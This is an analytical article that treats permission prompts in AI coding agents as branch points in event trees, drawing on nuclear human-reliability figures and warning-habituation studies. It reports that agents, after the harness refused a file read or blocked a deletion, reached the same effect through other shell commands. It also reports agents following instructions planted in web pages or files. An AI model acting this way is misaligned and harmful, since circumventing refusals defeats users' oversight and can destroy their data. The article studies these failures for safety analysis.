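# Human approval prompts as branch points in AI agent incidents

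## Agent actions, permission prompts and event trees

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to do software work for a person. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. It usually has the user's privileges, so it can delete or leak nearly anything the user could. Most agents stop before some actions and ask the user to approve or refuse. This request is called a permission prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval this way while the agent is running.

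A permission prompt is a safeguard whose value depends on whether it appears, who or what answers it, and what the agent does next. Engineers who study nuclear plant accidents ask similar questions about pumps and valves, and they organize the answers in a diagram called an event tree.

### How an agent comes to run a command

The model cannot run anything by itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a shell command or write a file. A second program, the harness, carries out the call and supplies the file access, the shell and the permission checks. Anthropic calls its harness Claude Code and the model inside it Claude.

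*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. The harness sends the user's request to the model, the model answers with a tool call, and the harness runs the call, possibly after asking the user. The output goes back to the model, which can then issue another call. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the fix in a text-only response, which ends the loop. The one-line request led to five tool calls, and the harness could have run each call, blocked it, or asked the user to approve it.

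The harness uses rules to choose which tool calls need a person's approval, and the rules differ between products. In the order Anthropic publishes for its developer kit, a call reaches the developer's approval function, which may ask a person, only if no earlier step has approved or blocked it. If the call is denied, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Much of what happens next depends on which of these it does.

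### The event tree

An event tree traces what can happen after one thing goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* defines it as a diagram that starts with an initiating event, meaning a challenge to a nuclear plant's operation, and branches on whether each system that could respond succeeds or fails. Every sequence ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

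The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016) to teach its reactor inspectors how to read event trees, which are used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The safeguards are listed across the top, as far as possible in the order they would act. Below each safeguard is a branch point, where by convention the upper line means success and the lower line means failure. Each path through the tree is one scenario, and the outcome at the end of the path is called an end state.

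Analysts also prune the tree by removing branch points that no longer affect the outcome. The course's tree for a medium-sized leak of reactor coolant has four safeguards: reactor shutdown, high-pressure water injection, containment cooling and high-pressure recirculation. Four yes-or-no branch points would give 16 paths, but the tree has only five, because once any safeguard fails, the core is damaged whatever the later ones do. Only the path on which all four safeguards work avoids core damage.

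In an event tree, the initiating event has a frequency, such as a number of times per year, and each branch has a probability. To find how often an end state occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency by every probability along the path. *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)* states that simple multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent. Otherwise, each probability has to be conditional on everything that has already happened on that path. Engineers use the word dependence for cases where one check's failure makes the next one's more likely. For a permission prompt, the refusal branch needs the probability that a person refuses given that the agent has proposed something harmful and a prompt has appeared, rather than the person's general refusal rate.

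The initiating event for a coding agent is usually its proposal of a harmful action that nobody asked for. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files, and likewise excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The causes varied. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell also reads as the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page, project file or similar material.

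The Commission's course groups initiating events by the response they require from the plant. By that test, these two accidents can share an event tree despite their differences, because in both a harmful command reaches the harness, which must run it, block it or ask a person for approval. The grouping is rough. An attacker can choose a command that looks harmless, so the tree may overstate the chance that the person at the prompt refuses it.

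### Before an incident and after one

An analyst who draws an event tree before an incident wants to know how often harm will follow. Because any branch could still occur, the analyst assigns each one a probability.

*Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation* (Smith, Kelly and colleagues, 2016), a course that Idaho National Laboratory produced for the Commission, explains how to analyse an incident by taking an existing risk model, imposing the conditions of the actual event on it (a step called mapping), and recalculating. Its example has an initiating event and four components, A to D. The core is damaged if any two of A, B and C fail, or if D fails on its own. With failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005, the chance of core damage once the initiating event has occurred is about 0.04. If C was already out of service when the event began, the analyst sets C to "failed", and the chance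 of core damage rises to about 0.28 because a failure of either A or B is now enough.

That second figure measures how exposed the plant was. It does not explain why C was out of service. To explain that, the investigator has to establish which way the sequence went at each branch point. Smith and colleagues want a chronology, the operators' actions, the equipment failures and their causes. For an agent, the equivalents would be the harness's log, the settings in force at the time, and the exact text of any prompt that appeared. An investigator who assumes that a prompt appeared because the product normally shows one may end up explaining a sequence of events that did not occur.

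### More than approve or refuse

It is tempting to draw approval as a single fork with "approved" on one side and "refused" on the other. The Commission's course allows a branch point to have more than two branches, each standing for a specific status of the safeguard, and approval has at least five:

- No prompt existed. The harness permits this kind of action by default, or the user had switched on a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without prompts.
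- A standing approval suppressed the prompt. The user had earlier written a rule or chosen "don't ask again", and the new command matched it.
- An automated reviewer decided. Anthropic, for instance, offers a mode in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests and allows or blocks each one before it runs.
- A person saw a prompt for this action and approved it.
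- A person saw a prompt for this action and refused it.

A missing prompt, a standing approval and an automated approval are different failures, but they look the same to the user because the command runs without interruption. If a standing approval let the command through, someone did make a decision, but about an earlier command. If a bypass mode was on, someone had decided to skip approval for every command that followed.

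Zhong and colleagues count the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). Missing prompts were therefore a more common problem in this collection than uninformative ones. The collection is weak evidence about everyday use, since 205 of the reports are GitHub issues, which people file when something has gone wrong and not when a prompt has worked.

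Knowing that a person approved a prompt does not establish what they approved. A prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a prompt from OpenAI's agent Codex that showed several shell commands chained together. Besides a plain yes, it offered the option of not being asked again about the middle command, which edits files in place. With a single keypress, the user could approve one action and give standing approval for later ones. Wang and colleagues object to "always allow" choices because they widen what an agent may do, and no principled mechanism narrows it again.

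After a refusal, the agent is still running and can try another way to do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues trace 77 reports to a gap between the harness's file tools, which follow its policies, and the shell, which does not. When the harness refused a read through its file tool, agents read the same file with a shell command, and when it blocked a deletion, they deleted with another command. Blocking rm, the usual delete command, does little to help because at least three other common commands have the same effect.

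Most of that evidence seems to concern refusals by rules, not by people. But the model gets a rejection message and keeps working in either case, so there is reason to expect the same behaviour after a person refuses. Someone who has just refused a deletion may read the next prompt more carefully, but the substitute command might match a standing approval and run without a prompt. The "refused" branch therefore needs a further branch point for whether the agent reached the same effect by another command, instead of ending in a safe outcome.

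### A worked tree

Every number in this example is invented, and the tree is simpler than the list of branches above. An agent proposes a harmful action. A prompt appears with probability 0.6; the remaining 0.4 covers missing prompts, standing approvals and automated approvals. If a prompt appears, the person refuses with probability 0.2, and for now a refusal ends that branch of the tree. If the action runs, somebody can undo the damage with probability 0.6.

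| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, damage undone | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.240 |
| No prompt, permanent loss | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Prompt, person refuses | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.120 |
| Prompt, person approves, damage undone | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.288 |
| Prompt, person approves, permanent loss | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.192 |

The probabilities of the two permanent-loss outcomes add up to (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) × 0.4 = 0.352. Without a prompt, the probability would be 0.40, so this prompt removes about an eighth of the risk. These probabilities assume that the agent has proposed the action. If it did so once in every thousand sessions, which is also an invented figure, about one session in 2,800 would end in permanent loss.

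A person who refused every harmful action they were asked to approve would reduce the probability of permanent loss only to 0.16, because 40% of harmful actions never trigger a prompt. If every harmful action triggered a prompt but the person still refused only one in five, the probability would be 0.32.

An investigator who knows only that a permanent loss occurred can also work backwards through the tree. On these numbers, the chance that a person had approved the action is 0.192 / 0.352, or about 55%, and the chance that no prompt appeared is about 45%. Human approvals would appear in more than half of the losses even though the prompt had made losses rarer, which is a reason not to judge a safeguard only by the accidents it failed to prevent.

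If a refused agent achieves the same effect with a different command in a quarter of cases, the probability of permanent loss rises by 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.012, to 0.364. The prompt's benefit falls by a quarter, from 0.048 to 0.036.

Two of the invented values are questionable. The chance of undoing the damage resembles a real figure, since 40% of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could determine recoverability described unrecoverable harm. But that figure covers only published incidents, and recoverability varies with the kind of harm: a deleted file may be in a backup, while a leaked password can't be taken back. The chance of refusal is even less reliable, because the tree holds it constant, although people tend to respond less to a warning the more often they see it (habituation).

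### Approval rate and miss rate

The approval rate for permission prompts is easy to confuse with the miss rate. The approval rate is the share of all prompts, harmless and harmful, that people approve. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through.

If one prompt in a hundred concerns a harmful action, a person who refuses only that prompt and a person who refuses only a harmless one both have an approval rate of 99%, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second has a miss rate of 100%.

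The miss rate belongs on the event tree, not the approval rate. The harness can calculate an approval rate by counting answers, but a miss rate also requires someone to review the actions and determine which were harmful. Its value depends on what counts as the check. In the invented example, the miss rate is 0.8 for the person answering prompts and 0.88 for the whole permission step, which includes harmful actions that never produced a prompt.

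## How nuclear and chemical plants count a human check

An event tree that includes a person needs an estimate of how often that person fails. Nuclear engineers have published such estimates since the 1970s, and chemical engineers use a simpler rule. In both industries, analysts typically give a human check a credit of ten, meaning they assume it cuts the risk to a tenth. Deciding when to give less credit is difficult because a checker often fails for the same reason as the person being checked.

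### Trees for human error

In the 1950s, researchers at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico began studying how human mistakes affect the reliability of nuclear weapons. One of them, A. D. Swain, named their approach the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962. Swain and Guttmann (1980) adapted it to power plants in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for comment whose final edition followed in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to carry out such an analysis as part of a full risk assessment.

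The analyst starts from a system failure, lists the human tasks that could contribute to it, estimates the chance of an error in each, and combines the estimates in a probability tree. This is an event tree whose branches are mostly human actions done correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a technician sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate a sensor. The tree forks at the setup and again at the calibration, and the chance of a bad calibration depends on whether the setup was done correctly.

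Swain and Guttmann give the example of an operator who has to reopen two valves after maintenance, in a system that works if either valve is open. The chance of forgetting a valve is 0.01. The valves are next to each other, and an operator who forgets one is sure to forget the other, so the chance of forgetting both is also 0.01, or one in 100. An analyst who assumed the two lapses were independent would calculate 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and understate the risk by a factor of 100.

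The tree can also include the chance that somebody catches an error in time, which human reliability analysts call a recovery factor. In another example from the handbook, a technician tests a diesel generator every week and has a 0.01 chance of leaving it offline. An inspector looks at it straight afterwards and has a 0.1 chance of not noticing. The generator therefore stays offline after one test in 1,000, and if nobody looks again, it stays that way until the next test. A further check on the fifth day, with a 0.05 chance of missing the problem, shortens the period in which the error could do harm, reducing the average share of time that the generator is unavailable from 0.001 to 0.0006.

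### How often a checker misses an error

The inspector's 0.1 is the general value in the handbook for one person checking another's work. Swain and Guttmann took it from the Reactor Safety Study, an earlier risk assessment for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because they had found no data that justified changing it. They then adjusted it by judgement for different kinds of check. Their 1980 draft gives these values:

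| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check in which the checker takes a measurement | 0.01 |
| Partner who reads out the steps and also checks the person doing them | 0.5 |
| Second checker, after a first has missed the error | 0.5 |
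| Third and later checkers | No credit |

The values apply only if the check takes place and the thing to check is directly visible and needs no interpretation. They are also rough, with a range of 0.05 to 0.5 for the 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.9 for the 0.20.

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when the inspectors watched passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. A checker in a power plant usually looks for something well defined, so the handbook uses a figure near the better end of that range. Where a check involves rare errors of many kinds, the same evidence would support a figure nearer the worse end.

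The main psychological explanation is expectation. A checker who thinks an operator is reliable expects the work to be right and can miss an error in plain view. When the operator is a novice, the checker expects mistakes and looks more carefully. That is why the probability of missing an error is half as high for a one-off check of a novice as for a routine check, even though the checker may be the same person.

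Expectation also limits what extra checkers can add. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment with experienced inspectors at an electronics plant. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, each of the next two found about another 15%, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing. If each inspection had independently caught 45% of the remaining defects, the first three would have found about 83% of the total instead of about 75%, and the later ones would have kept finding some. The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas Swain and Guttmann warn that a third or fourth checker in a power plant is likely to regard the task as "make-work".

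Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that checking can backfire because operators take less care when they know somebody will check their work. If the checker misses one error in ten, the operator's error rate would have to rise more than tenfold for the check to make things worse, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they covered. Their reply depends on that miss rate, though. If the checker misses half of the errors, a doubling of the operator's error rate is enough to cancel the benefit.

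The condition that the check takes place can fail even when an inspector is present. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his own procedures, then watch over the assembler's shoulder as the assembler applied it. Instead, the assembler called over the inspector, his friend Joe, and told him the torque. He then tightened the bolt while looking back at Joe, not at the meter, until Joe said it was fine. A proper inspection would have caught about nine errors in ten, but this one caught none, so an analyst who gave it the normal credit would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 10.

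The handbook separately estimates a 0.001 chance that people fail to start a required check and a 0.5 chance that they misuse a checklist, for instance by doing several steps and then ticking them all off together. Some reviewers thought even the 0.5 was too optimistic. On these figures, people nearly always carry out the check in some form, but about half the time they do it differently from how the analyst assumed.

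### When one check's failure makes the next more likely

Swain and Guttmann thought that people's actions were rarely completely independent. They treated dependence as a continuous scale and marked five points on it: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. The analyst chooses a level by judgement, using some guidelines. Dependence rises when two actions are close together in time and space, or when the person sees them as a single job. It rises between two people when they have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher.

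The handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with somebody preparing a tax return. If they add up a column of figures and immediately add it up again in the same direction, dependence is high and they will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes dependence low, although they may still misread the same 3 as an 8 both times. If they wait a day, the two sums are practically independent. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because they will probably interpret it the same way the next day. A firm that prepares the return from the customer's records depends on them completely, so it can't detect a false but believable expense. Similarly, a user who sees only an agent's own description of a command can't detect what the description omits.

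Each level has an equation for the chance that the second check fails when the first has already failed. In the equations, N is the second check's basic failure probability, the chance that it would fail if nothing had gone wrong before it. The last column shows the credit the second check should get at each level if N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails | With N = 0.1 | Credit |
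|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | none |

All five dependence levels use the same form of equation, which moves the failure probability some fraction of the way from N, its value under independence, to 1, which is certain failure. The fraction is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high, and 1 for complete. At N = 0.1, low dependence therefore adds 1/20 of the remaining 0.9, or 0.045.

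If two independent checkers each miss one error in ten, both will miss one error in 100. At high dependence, both will miss about one in 18 (0.1 × 0.55), so the second checker reduces the number of errors that get through by slightly less than half.

At high dependence, making the second checker more careful barely lowers the probability that it misses an error the first one missed. If N, the second checker's failure probability when working independently, falls from 0.1 to 0.01, that probability falls only from 0.55 to 0.505. Even a checker with N = 0 would miss half of the errors that the first one missed. In this model, a mediocre independent checker therefore catches more of those errors than an excellent but highly dependent one.

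The equations cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Swain and Guttmann left out cases where people take extra care after a mistake because they considered such cases relatively rare in nuclear plants, where the usual atmosphere is cooperative.

### Where the dependence values came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions of a twentieth, a seventh and a half because these gave believable answers for the error rates typical of nuclear plants. The fractions did not come from measurements, and Swain and Guttmann described them as interim values. The 1980 draft describes two alternatives they rejected. A logarithmic scale gave joint failure probabilities that they found unrealistically low. Spacing the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters made the jump from zero to low dependence much too large.

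Engineers have used THERP's dependency equations ever since. In the conference paper *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the equations have not changed in more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. They also write that the values had no documented technical basis, which is slightly harsh. The draft handbook does explain the choice, but the explanation concerns how plausible the results looked to two experienced analysts.

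To estimate dependence from data, Yang and Park solve the equations for the degree of dependence. They count how often people who failed one action also failed the next, then calculate what fraction of the way from N to 1 that rate lies. If two people fail the first action and one of them also fails the second, the rate is 0.5. When N is very small, the degree of dependence is then almost exactly 50%, the handbook's "high" level.

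The researchers collected their data from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simplified simulator. They set N to 0.001, a value from another human reliability method, because any error rate observed in the experiment might already include the effects of earlier actions.

The paper's eight example pairs of actions had estimated dependence ranging from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's low and moderate levels of 5% and 14%. But each estimate rests on only one or two people who failed both actions, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student. If nobody had failed both actions in a pair, its estimate would have been zero, so examples of this kind can't show what is typical.

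Yang and Park also tested which features of a pair of actions predicted the degree of dependence. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different parts of the control interface, and about 40 points lower when they were different types of task. It was about 28 points higher when the actions needed different kinds of thinking. They suggest that a diagnosis followed by the matching action may be one continuous task. The six features together explained little more than a third of the variation in dependence.

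The paper calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't offer replacement equations. It also covers one person performing successive steps, while a check normally involves a second person, so it provides little direct evidence about checkers. Its firmest contribution is to confirm that an industry has relied for forty years on numbers that nobody had tested. The 0.55 in the table above is best treated as an expert's estimate of "about half".

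### Independent protection layers in chemical plants

Chemical plants often use a simpler method, layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one accident scenario, like a single path of an event tree, and multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by each qualifying safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. In an invented example, if a tank overfills once in ten years and two qualifying safeguards each fail one time in ten, the accident happens about once in 1,000 years. The method has no levels of dependence, so a safeguard gets full credit if it qualifies as an independent protection layer and no credit otherwise.

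To count as an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard must be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) apply these tests to people in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*.

- Specific: the response must be capable of preventing this particular accident. The operator has to be strong enough to close the valve, fast enough to do it in time, and trained for this alarm.
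- Independent: no single failure may disable two layers, or both start the accident and disable a layer. This covers everything the layer needs, including sensors and pipework. If the plant's ordinary control system already counts as a layer, an alarm that sounds through the same system normally can't count as another.
- Dependable: the plant must maintain the safeguard, test it, and hold data that support the failure probability it claims. A procedure and a training course are not enough.
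- Auditable: somebody must check from time to time that the testing happens and that its results justify the credit.

Under the independence test, if an operator's error started the event, the analyst may not count on the same operator to stop it. Bridges and colleagues reason that whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue, distraction, overwork or a faulty instruction, is probably still present when the operator has to act again. Nuclear analysts reach nearly the same result. Swain and Guttmann recommend little or no credit for people who check their own work, but leave the analyst to judge each case.

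An example from a plant that stores liquid in large spheres shows how the tests work. In one scenario, operators watching the level reading fail to switch away from a nearly empty sphere. That reading also drives a low-level alarm, which an inspector examines every year, as government regulations require. The analysts gave the alarm no credit because the reading was already part of the cause. They accepted a second alarm, which uses a separate sensor and gives operators more than 60 minutes to respond, provided that the plant wrote down the correct response and every operator practised it once a year. Because an operator's lapse started this event, the paper's own rule would require somebody else to answer the second alarm, but the published entry doesn't specify who.

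### What an operator's response to an alarm is worth

The usual failure probability for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1. Some firms give alarms no credit because people make mistakes, and others have claimed a risk reduction factor of 100, which implies a failure probability of 0.01.

Bridges and colleagues, consultants who help plants qualify human responses, reject the first position because instruments fail too, and because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. They also limit the credit to a factor of ten. In their experience, even at plants that manage every human factor very well, operators who have to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm fail about one time in ten, or slightly less often.

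An estimate for diagnosis gives the factor of 100 some support. Bridges and colleagues cite Swain's 1983 estimate that a control-room worker has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with ten minutes to think, and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. But the operator also has to notice the alarm beforehand and act correctly afterwards, and the whole response is at least as likely to fail as its least reliable step.

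The 0.1 therefore depends mainly on the longest the operator can take and still prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually want this limit to be no more than half the time the process takes to reach the accident, and at least ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or five if everything happens in the control room. They accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has 15 minutes or more to detect, diagnose and act, has explicit instructions, does not need other people's help, and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise the plant has to calculate or measure the probability.

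The calculation multiplies a lowest possible error probability of 0.0008 by factors such as practice, stress, fatigue and procedures. For an operator who practises the response once a year, the probability is about 0.022. Slight fatigue, which the method treats as normal for the industry, doubles that to 0.044, still under the 0.1 limit for credit. But the method also treats as normal procedures that are missing in the field or at most 75% accurate, and these multiply the probability by 20, to 0.88. The response then gets no credit, so on these figures a plant has to be better than normal to deserve the usual credit.

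Bridges and colleagues prefer to measure operators' responses. At three companies, a supervisor or engineer gave a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The published sample covers 12 alarms and 98 drills. Operators took between two and seven minutes on average, the time limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

But each alarm had only 5 to 12 drills. If operators really failed 45% of the time, five drills in a row without a failure would still happen about one time in 20, so a perfect record on a single alarm can't establish a failure probability of 0.1. If all 98 drills are comparable, as the companies believed, a similar calculation rules out failure probabilities above about 0.03. That supports a credit of 10 but not 100, which would need about 300 drills without a failure. The drills also didn't test the first step, noticing the alarm,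 because an operator who has just received a card can't miss it.

### Checks that happen without being independent

Drills and audits can show that a response works, but records often show only that a check took place. For example, many hospitals require a second person to check a drug before a patient receives it, and that person is supposed to work out the answer separately. Westbrook and colleagues found that staff complied with mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, but truly independent checks took place in only about 1% of drug administrations.

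The THERP values suggest how much the difference could matter, although they are nuclear estimates, not hospital measurements. Suppose staff carry out 90% of required checks, all of them independent, and a checker misses one error in ten. Then 19% of errors get through, made up of the 10% that nobody checks and a tenth of the rest. Now suppose that only 1% of required checks are done independently and 89% are highly dependent, with a miss rate of 0.55. The share of errors that get through rises to about 59%, but an auditor who counted signatures would see the same records in both cases.

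*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper for the chemical engineers' Hazards 28 conference, reviewed human checks across hazardous industries and found that confidence in them exceeds the evidence that they work. It cites a 2012 systematic review of double-checking medicines, which found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. It found no evidence that the checking techniques from the nuclear and energy industries are effective. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that checks fail, but it means that the credit of ten rests mostly on judgement wherever nobody has run drills.

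Part of the trouble is that people use the same words for different things. Watson and Sides quote a US Department of Energy handbook that defines independent verification as a check by somebody separated from the original action by both time and distance. In a peer check, the handbook says, two people work together at the same time and place and agree that the action is correct before one of them performs it. Health care uses "double-checking" for reviewing your own work, reviewing it together with a colleague, and having a colleague review it separately. On the THERP scale, these could range from nearly complete dependence to almost none.

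Checks also differ in whether they are meant to prevent an error or reveal one that has already happened. Watson and Sides note that a check that reveals an error helps only if the system leaves time to correct it before it has an effect. The fifth-day check on the diesel generator would come too late if the plant needed the generator on the fourth day.

The consultancy where Watson and Sides work also reviewed checks at a British nuclear operator, where records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking tasks. The paper gives no counts, but the reasons checks failed resemble those in the hospital literature. Checks had become habitual and involved little real appraisal. Staff assumed somebody else would spot any error, junior staff hesitated to challenge people who outranked them, and time pressure led some to skip checks. Some checks had also been badly designed from the start,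 because organisations often add a check as a "knee-jerk" reaction to an accident without considering how the check itself could fail.

Watson and Sides use the example of two pairs of operators to show how far practice can drift under the same instructions for confirming that it is safe to move hazardous material. In the first pair, the operators choose to do the full set of checks separately and at different times, which makes the result more reliable than the procedure requires. In the second pair, one operator does the checks while the other watches and accepts the result. Watson and Sides recommend that when a check has to be independent, the checker should work at a different time and place, use different information, and know which failure the check is meant to catch.

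Watson and Sides think the design of the task is often at fault when a check fails, though managers tend to blame competence or culture because checking looks simple. Once two-person checks had become a superficial routine at the nuclear operator, staff took safety-critical checks in general less seriously, including the independent verifications that were supposed to be stronger.

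## Warning dialogs in browsers, phones and Windows

Power plants and hospitals seldom know how often their human checks fail, because few of them count the errors that get through. Counting is easier in software, where a browser can log every warning it displays and whether the user heeded it. Researchers have also tested warnings on volunteers in brain scanners and through a fake app store. The results vary widely. In 2013, users of one browser clicked through 7% of its warnings about malicious websites, while users of another clicked through 70% of its warnings about possibly insecure connections.

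### Why people click through

Habituation is the usual explanation for a careless click. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes one theory of how it works. When people first see something, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later sightings with that model. If the two match, the response weakens and the person relies on memory instead of looking again. A person can habituate to a warning without deciding to ignore it, and while still believing that it matters.

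People may also click through a warning because they have learned from experience that most are false alarms. For example, a browser often can't distinguish an attack on a secure connection from a badly configured website. Or they may not understand the dialog because it uses unfamiliar terms or doesn't explain what will happen next.

Clicking through can also be a reasonable judgement that reading takes more time than it saves. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Herley whose title refers to the "rational rejection" of security advice. In an invented example, reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the damage from approving it takes an hour to repair. Reading all 1,000 would take nearly three hours and save one. If the harmful prompt would destroy a week's work, reading them all would be worth the time. People rarely know how likely a given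 prompt is to be harmful or how bad the damage would be, and they may ignore losses that fall on others.

These explanations predict different behaviour. People who don't understand a warning will get it wrong the first time they see it. Habituation needs repetition, and it should ease after a rest or when the warning looks different, even if the danger stays the same. False alarms should matter only to people who have learned that earlier warnings were false, and people who weigh the risk against the inconvenience should take more care when more is at stake. Researchers can't separate these causes using a log that records only the click, so the most useful studies hold some of them constant.

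### Habituation in the scanner

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for habituation directly instead of inferring it from clicks. They showed people security warnings repeatedly in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

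The group also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance, and tested it in the scanner and by tracking people's mouse movements. According to Temple University's (2017) account of the research, a cursor that goes straight to the "Agree" button suggests that the person didn't read the window, while one that wanders over the page first suggests that they did. The changing warning held attention better on both measures. The mouse test is indirect, though, since a cursor may also wander because a window looks unfamiliar.

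In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that brain activity fell when people saw repeated security warnings, and also fell, though less, when they saw repeated pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works. Lower brain activity therefore doesn't show that anybody was careless.

A single session can't show whether people recover from habituation overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half rotated through four variants, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.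 The researchers used pictures that appeared only once as a baseline to separate habituation from tiredness.

The average number of times a participant's eyes paused on an image (a fixation) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning was repeated, or three quarters over its four showings. By the next day, it had risen by a little over a third of a fixation, about half of the drop. The brain scans also showed recovery on days two to four, but no significant recovery on day five.

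Fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than on unchanging ones within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week. The researchers also expected people to recover better overnight from the changing warnings, but found no sign of this. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reported the same lasting advantage for changing warnings over a five-day experiment.

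These experiments measured attention in an artificial setting. Participants saw 260 images in about 15 minutes while lying in a scanner, and their answers had no effect on their computers. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that people might glance at a familiar warning and still do the right thing, because they recognise it and have already decided how to respond.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

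Vance and colleagues built an Android app store to test whether fading attention changes what people do, and pretended to have no connection with it. Every weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps from a list of ten, using their own phones. Before each download, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Students were to reject any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data.

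Of the 134 students who started, 102 completed at least seven days. Each saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and the group saw 7,248 in total, of which 2,695 included a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warning always had the same layout and colours, although the permissions listed in it changed each time. For the other 47, its appearance changed at random each time. The researchers made 16 variants, half of them animated, and rotated them in sets of four so that students would not get used to them.

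Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warning stayed the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning changed rejected 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and about 1.2% with the changing design. A typical student saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, enough to reduce the odds to roughly a seventh of their starting value with the unchanging design and about two fifths with the changing one.

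The odds of a student rejecting a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more from warnings. According to the model, that offsets the effect of about 29 earlier warnings. The estimate is imprecise and only just passes a one-sided significance test. As in the scanner experiment, breaks did not help more when the warnings changed in appearance.

Misunderstanding can't account for much of the decline in this experiment, because all of the students had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject, and at the end they rated the forbidden permissions about 6 out of 7 for concern and the harmless ones about 2. False alarms are harder to rule out as an explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't signal any real danger.

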